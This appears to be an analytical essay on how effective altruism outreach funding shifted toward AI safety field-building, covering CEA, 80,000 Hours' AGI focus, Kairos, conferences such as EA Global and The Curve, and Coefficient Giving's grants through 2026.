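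Both times, Open Philanthropy said that its opinion of student groups hadn't changed. This is fairly easy to believe, because both kinds of group left the same programme within about a year, for nearly the same reason. Habryka also recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that university groups did much better than most of their other grants. The programme cost only about $2.3 million a year, or 1.5% of the $150 million that the same team gave away in 2025. A funder that wanted to abandon EA outreach could have saved far more by cutting its support for CEA.

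From January 2025, Open Philanthropy would still pay a graduate student to run an AI safety group part-time, but CEA offered no such stipend for an EA group. CEA had taken over funding two full-time organisers. CEA's grants for group expenses set amounts for particular items, whereas Open Philanthropy's money had been flexible. One organiser wrote that a part-time grant from Open Philanthropy had been what helped most in starting their group.

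Another commenter asked whether organisers who needed a salary should apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants for building the EA community. CEA hadn't yet coordinated fully with the fund, and advised these organisers to apply to Open Philanthropy before the deadline.

Under the old programme, one team read applications from both EA and AI safety groups and could fund whichever looked better at a given university. CEA now chooses among EA groups, and Kairos among AI safety groups. Coefficient Giving chooses between the two kinds when it decides how much to give each organisation, so a real shift of money would appear in the size of those grants.

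Funders can also pay individuals directly, as the Long-Term Future Fund does. Marius Hobbhahn began his AI safety research in 2022 with one of its grants. He told Bergal that personal grants had settled his worries about money and a stable career, and that knowing someone thought he was worth betting on motivated him. Grants like this help people who already want to do the work, so they complement student groups more than replace them.

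### CEA stays with every cause

When the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was looking for a new chief executive, its search committee was open to choosing someone who would focus CEA only on AI. Robinson, who got the job, told EA Global about this in CEA's *Three journeys for effective altruism*. In August 2024 he committed CEA to staying principles-first.

Robinson listed four principles. Scope sensitivity means caring much more about saving a thousand lives than about saving ten. Scout mindset means trying to find out what's true instead of defending what you already think. Impartiality means helping those who need it most, even if they are far away or unlike you. The last principle is to recognise tradeoffs, since time and money are limited.

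Robinson expected these principles to attract people like himself, whom an appeal about one cause would miss. A friend had tried for years, without success, to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA. Robinson regarded AI safety as a delusion of privileged people in the Bay Area. He then joined Open Philanthropy, first on a global health team, and changed his mind after many hours talking with people who shared his values but ranked causes differently. This is one case, told by someone whose job is to promote EA, but it fits Gledhill's claim about the people an AI safety group wouldn't attract.

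Robinson also valued the exchange between causes. For example, AI safety advocates had asked experienced animal welfare campaigners how to get companies to adopt safety measures voluntarily. He thought the two groups would probably never have worked together without EA.

Robinson thought a portfolio should include both general outreach and building particular fields, that CEA was well placed to do the outreach, and that people could reasonably disagree about the proportions. He didn't say that general outreach was much better, so a funder could agree with him and still give its next dollar to AI safety.

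CEA's programmes also already include a lot of material on AI. At the 2023 EA Global conferences, a third of main-stage sessions covered subjects common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% were about existential risk, 21% about global health and 15% about animal welfare. Existential risk, which includes pandemics as well as AI, therefore made up about 43% of all main-stage content. CEA's introductory course spent its first three weeks on global health and animal welfare examples, and the next three on longtermism, AI and the idea that this may be the most important century in history.

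Some of this is due to CEA's funding. When Robinson wrote, most of CEA's money came from Open Philanthropy's team for catastrophic risks. He thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. To get more funding, CEA had to show progress on the measures its funders cared about. CEA staff also tended to put existential risk first.

Robinson also worried about relying on experts who may already agree with one another. If leaders at a coordination meeting rank existential risk highest, CEA may invite more people who work on it to the next meeting, and their votes will seem to confirm the ranking.

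In March 2025 CEA announced that it would try to grow EA again. Robinson and Howie (2025), in *Stewardship*, said that CEA had deliberately put growth aside in 2024 while it hired staff and cut costs. They now wanted more people in EA, a better reputation for it, and more sources of money. They called the reliance on a few funders one of the greatest risks to the community's long-term resilience.

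The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) beat its first targets, which were for growth of 7.5% to 10% in 2025. Robinson and Howie's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that the number of people engaging with CEA's programmes rose by 20% to 25% at every level of involvement, and that CEA did this without increasing its spending. CEA's *CEA is growing again* makes the weaker claim that costs hadn't risen disproportionately.

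This growth followed two years of moderate decline. If engagement had fallen by 10% in each of those years (an invented figure), growth of 23% would only have brought it back to where it began. A person who reads more of the EA Forum may also never change careers. Still, the results are evidence that the FTX collapse didn't leave EA unable to recruit. CEA plans to keep growing in 2026 and to aim for much faster growth from 2027.

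EA events also raise money for other causes. From April to December 2024, people at 11 EA conferences made 203 new pledges to donate, including trial pledges. Giving What We Can estimated that these would produce $9.8 million over the donors' lifetimes, or about $48,000 per pledge. The estimate includes money people would have given anyway. A funder who counts only AI safety careers would give these donations little or no weight, while one who cares about several causes might think they justify a good part of the conferences' cost.

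### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

80,000 Hours made the opposite choice in the same month that CEA published its strategy. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it wrote that it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and that there was a window to influence AI before governments and companies settled on laws and norms. It planned to put its active effort into AI and do little or no new research on careers in unrelated areas. Its old articles would stay online, and its job board would still list some jobs in other causes, but with a higher bar for including them.

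80,000 Hours said this wasn't a big change in one sense, since it had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 and its advisers already prioritised people interested in AI. But it also expected to do less to build the EA community. Because 80,000 Hours had been one of the most common influences in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, the change probably moved more outreach from EA to AI safety than the handovers of student groups did. Grant data alone would not show this shift, because the recipient stayed the same.

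The announcement drew many objections, several from people who were themselves worried about AI. One commenter, who worked on AI full-time, thought 80,000 Hours attracted people who had a general wish to do good and would now fail to reach some of them. Another said that no newer organisation could quickly replace 80,000 Hours, which had thirteen years of experience in career advice, a trusted name and a prominent website. That commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to put its AI work under a separate name and keep at least a small version of the original.

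An organiser at the University of Chicago said their EA group had always encouraged people who finished its course to apply for a call with 80,000 Hours. The group's organisers were already uncomfortable presenting the call as advice on every kind of EA career, and now expected to stop referring people to it. Others suggested Probably Good, which advises on a wider range of causes. One group had started giving career advice itself, in two conversations with each participant.

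80,000 Hours staff accepted much of this. In one reply, they acknowledged that the change might lose the organisation some of its traditional audience, which could even reduce its impact on AI. But they hoped to reach new people, including older professionals who might respond to urgency more than to the earlier message. They thought the website didn't convey how soon AGI might arrive, and that an organisation that promises readers the most important information shouldn't hide what it believes. One commenter agreed that being open about where the advice leads was better than only seeming neutral.

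Koehler replied that creating a separate organisation would take a lot of time and that the change was urgent. 80,000 Hours was still considering a second website, but she leaned weakly towards changing the existing one. Her main reason was that 80,000 Hours could be neutral between causes without giving them equal space. If it compared the causes and concluded that AI matters most, she thought it should tell people so.

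Koehler's argument is strong on grounds of honesty, but it doesn't address the worry about recruitment. Someone like Robinson may become interested in AI only after a few years of thinking about other problems, and may never return to a website that starts with AGI. 80,000 Hours could test this by asking new readers which problems interest them and checking two years later how many of those who didn't mention AI are working on it. If few readers from before March 2025 made that switch, the open entry point did little for AI safety.

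Another commenter asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' reputation if AI levelled off at an impressive but manageable stage. The organisation had said it would identify signs that the strategy was failing and revisit its priorities after 2025, but that it would need a fairly strong reason to change course. It didn't name the signs in the announcement. A donor who cares about this could ask for a test with a set date, such as a review of the policy if AGI forecasts move ten years later, though so far they have mostly moved earlier.

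CEA's chief of staff, Oscar Howie, was sad to lose 80,000 Hours as a partner in looking after EA in general, but saw its decision as applying EA principles to new information. He said CEA might fill some of the gaps. The two organisations share a funder and many beliefs about AI but still disagreed about what to do. This is some evidence that the choice depends on what an organisation is good at as well as how much it worries about AI.

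People also kept moving between the two kinds of work. Aric Floyd hosts *AI in Context*, a video series from 80,000 Hours that is one of the best-known pieces of AI outreach. He told Bergal that he found the wider EA community in 2020, years before the series was planned, through an online student summit run by CEA. He later met Chana Messinger while both were teaching at a summer programme, and she brought him into the video project.

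### EA Global and the AI-only conferences

The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025) describes a Berkeley conference for people who disagree about AI, including staff from AI companies, officials, academics, investors and journalists. The conference had 220 participants in 2024, and 250 were planned for October 2025.

EA Global is several times larger. The Boston conference had 1,000 to 1,500 people, judging by one attendee's estimate of how many people there worked on global health. EA events also take place in more countries. For mid-August to December 2025, *Upcoming EA conferences in 2025* (2025) listed an EA Global in New York, EAGx events in São Paulo, Berlin, Singapore, Australasia, Amsterdam and India, and smaller summits in cities such as Paris and Vancouver.

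FAR.AI, a research organisation, runs workshops that resemble academic conferences. At its San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in machine learning, presented a design for AI systems that make predictions without pursuing goals. Such talks are useful to people who already do research, but a second-year student wondering whether to work on AI might get little out of them.

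| Event | People | How much is about AI | Mainly for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EA Global | 1,000–1,500 in Boston | At most about 43% of main-stage content in 2023 was specific to existential risk, including AI | People from any cause who understand EA principles |
| The Curve | 220 in 2024, 250 planned for 2025 | All | Invited and selected people with different views on AI |
| Kairos's workshops | About 30 each | Most, with some biosecurity | People considering a move into the field |

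If attendees' interests match the content, an AI-only conference could cost at least about 2.3 times as much per person as EA Global (1 ÷ 0.43) and still reach as many people interested in AI per dollar. This assumes that the two audiences are equally good and that attendees who work on other causes get nothing from EA Global that matters to the funder. Robinson's history suggests that the second assumption understates EA Global's value.

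Costs can also change quickly. CEA cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24%, in 2024, and its events team said that savings at EA Global were a large part of this. The team had hired someone to help cut costs. An old figure for the cost of an EA Global place could therefore make AI-only events seem better value than they are.

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal asked for larger events about AI risk that include newcomers, on the model of EA Global. The funder most interested in AI therefore wants something quite like an EA conference, but only about AI. None of the AI-only events in the table fits this description. The Curve selects people who already have a view or a position, and a workshop for 30 people can't give a student the chance to meet hundreds of professionals.

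CEA might be a good organisation to run it. Robinson thought its events team had more capacity than any other in the EA community, and it had already supported two summits on existential risk and tried a Bay Area EA Global on global catastrophic risks. People outside CEA can build events too, though they may also come from EA. Rachel Weinberg, who founded The Curve, started an EA group at her university and named getting into EA as the first of her important influences.

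### Who got the money by 2026

The capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its 11 staff were about a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers. Bergal said the team was now mostly focused on AI, and all six projects she highlighted as worth starting concerned AI. But when she listed the team's largest grantees to Buck Shlegeris, CEA came second, after MATS. The list also included 80,000 Hours, Constellation, BlueDot, FAR.AI's events and Tarbell, which trains journalists to cover AI.

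The grants that Open Philanthropy and its recipients have published are hard to divide neatly between effective altruism outreach and AI safety field-building. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project* records $886,285 for advising and training AI safety groups. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* dates that grant to October 2024, before the EA groups moved to CEA. Kairos received a further $195,000 in June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* records about $1.6 million for an AI safety research centre in March 2025.

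In the table below, a recipient is "AI safety" if most of its work is on AI risk, even if it also does some work on pandemics, and "mixed" if it also serves EA groups or a general audience. The table lists only examples, so adding them up wouldn't give the team's overall split.

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University organisers | $6.8 million | 2022–2024 | Mixed |
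| Lightcone Infrastructure, mainly for LessWrong | $3.0 million over two years | 2023 | Mixed |
| Kairos | $0.9 million | October 2024 | AI safety |
| London Initiative for Safe AI | $1.6 million | March 2025 | AI safety |
| Kairos | $0.2 million | June 2025 | AI safety |
| Kairos | $50 million over two years | 2026 | AI safety |

The last row shows the shift most clearly. CEA's 24% cut implies that it spent about $25 million in 2023 and $19 million in 2024. Kairos will have $25 million a year, about a third more than CEA spent on all its conferences, groups, online work and other programmes in 2024. Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and 12 when it announced the grant in the second half of the year.

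CEA's budget also gives a rough idea of how much of Coefficient Giving's outreach money goes to EA in general. If CEA spent $19 million again in 2025 and the capacity-building team supplied between half and all of it, that would be roughly 6% to 12% of the team's $150 million. The true share could differ, because a grant made in one year may cover several years and the team supports other EA-related work. But even if the estimate is off by a factor of two, most of the money goes to organisations that concentrate on AI or other catastrophic risks.

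The figures show that additional funding in 2026 was going mainly to AI safety, but this does not necessarily mean Coefficient Giving thinks EA outreach has become a bad investment. An organisation that doubles its staff in six months can use a lot of new money, while CEA was deliberately cutting costs until recently. A funder may also expect diminishing returns from giving CEA more money and still think its existing programmes are excellent.

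Kairos has some results to support its growth. Its programme for student groups grew from 15 organisers per semester to more than 100, and SPAR, its research programme, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many of the new applications were weaker, but the number of strong ones also rose. Some applicants said that events such as the attack on Hugging Face in July had made them interested in AI safety. Such events help recruitment, but they also mean that more of these people might have found the field without Kairos.

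Kairos found about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in one of its programmes. It used an AI agent to search for them and then checked each one by hand. Staff thought a large share wouldn't have got those jobs without Kairos, based on surveys from before and after the programmes and because many had used no other AI safety programme. Comparing participants with a control group of rejected applicants would give better evidence.

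At $100,000 per person placed (an illustrative figure), the new $50 million grant would have to produce 500 placements in two years, compared with about 80 in roughly the first two years. Some of the money will go to other things, such as helping people start organisations, so placements aren't the only measure of its success.

Kairos has also become more optimistic about students. It used to think the best people in its programmes would need one to three years to have an impact, so it considered moving away from early-career work. It now estimates five to nine months. This estimate covers only the most promising people, perhaps the top 10% in SPAR and the top 30% of group organisers, and partly reflects people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs. If the new estimate is right, short timelines are a weaker objection to student groups than Kairos used to think, and the same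 would be true for EA groups whose members move as fast.

Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that too few people can find and check projects for them. It estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving was hiring grantmakers at the time, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. But the claim makes Rose's explanation for the handovers more plausible, because someone who could direct $30 million has little time to discuss small expenses such as catering with a student group, whether the group is about EA or AI.

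Coefficient Giving also tells outside donors that it can typically find them AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal ones Good Ventures pays for, partly because Good Ventures isn't well placed to support some kinds of work. These donors want to fund AI safety, so they may give little to general EA outreach unless they think it helps with AI. CEA wants more sources of funding, but it will have to persuade these donors that outreach does help, or find others who care about its other causes.
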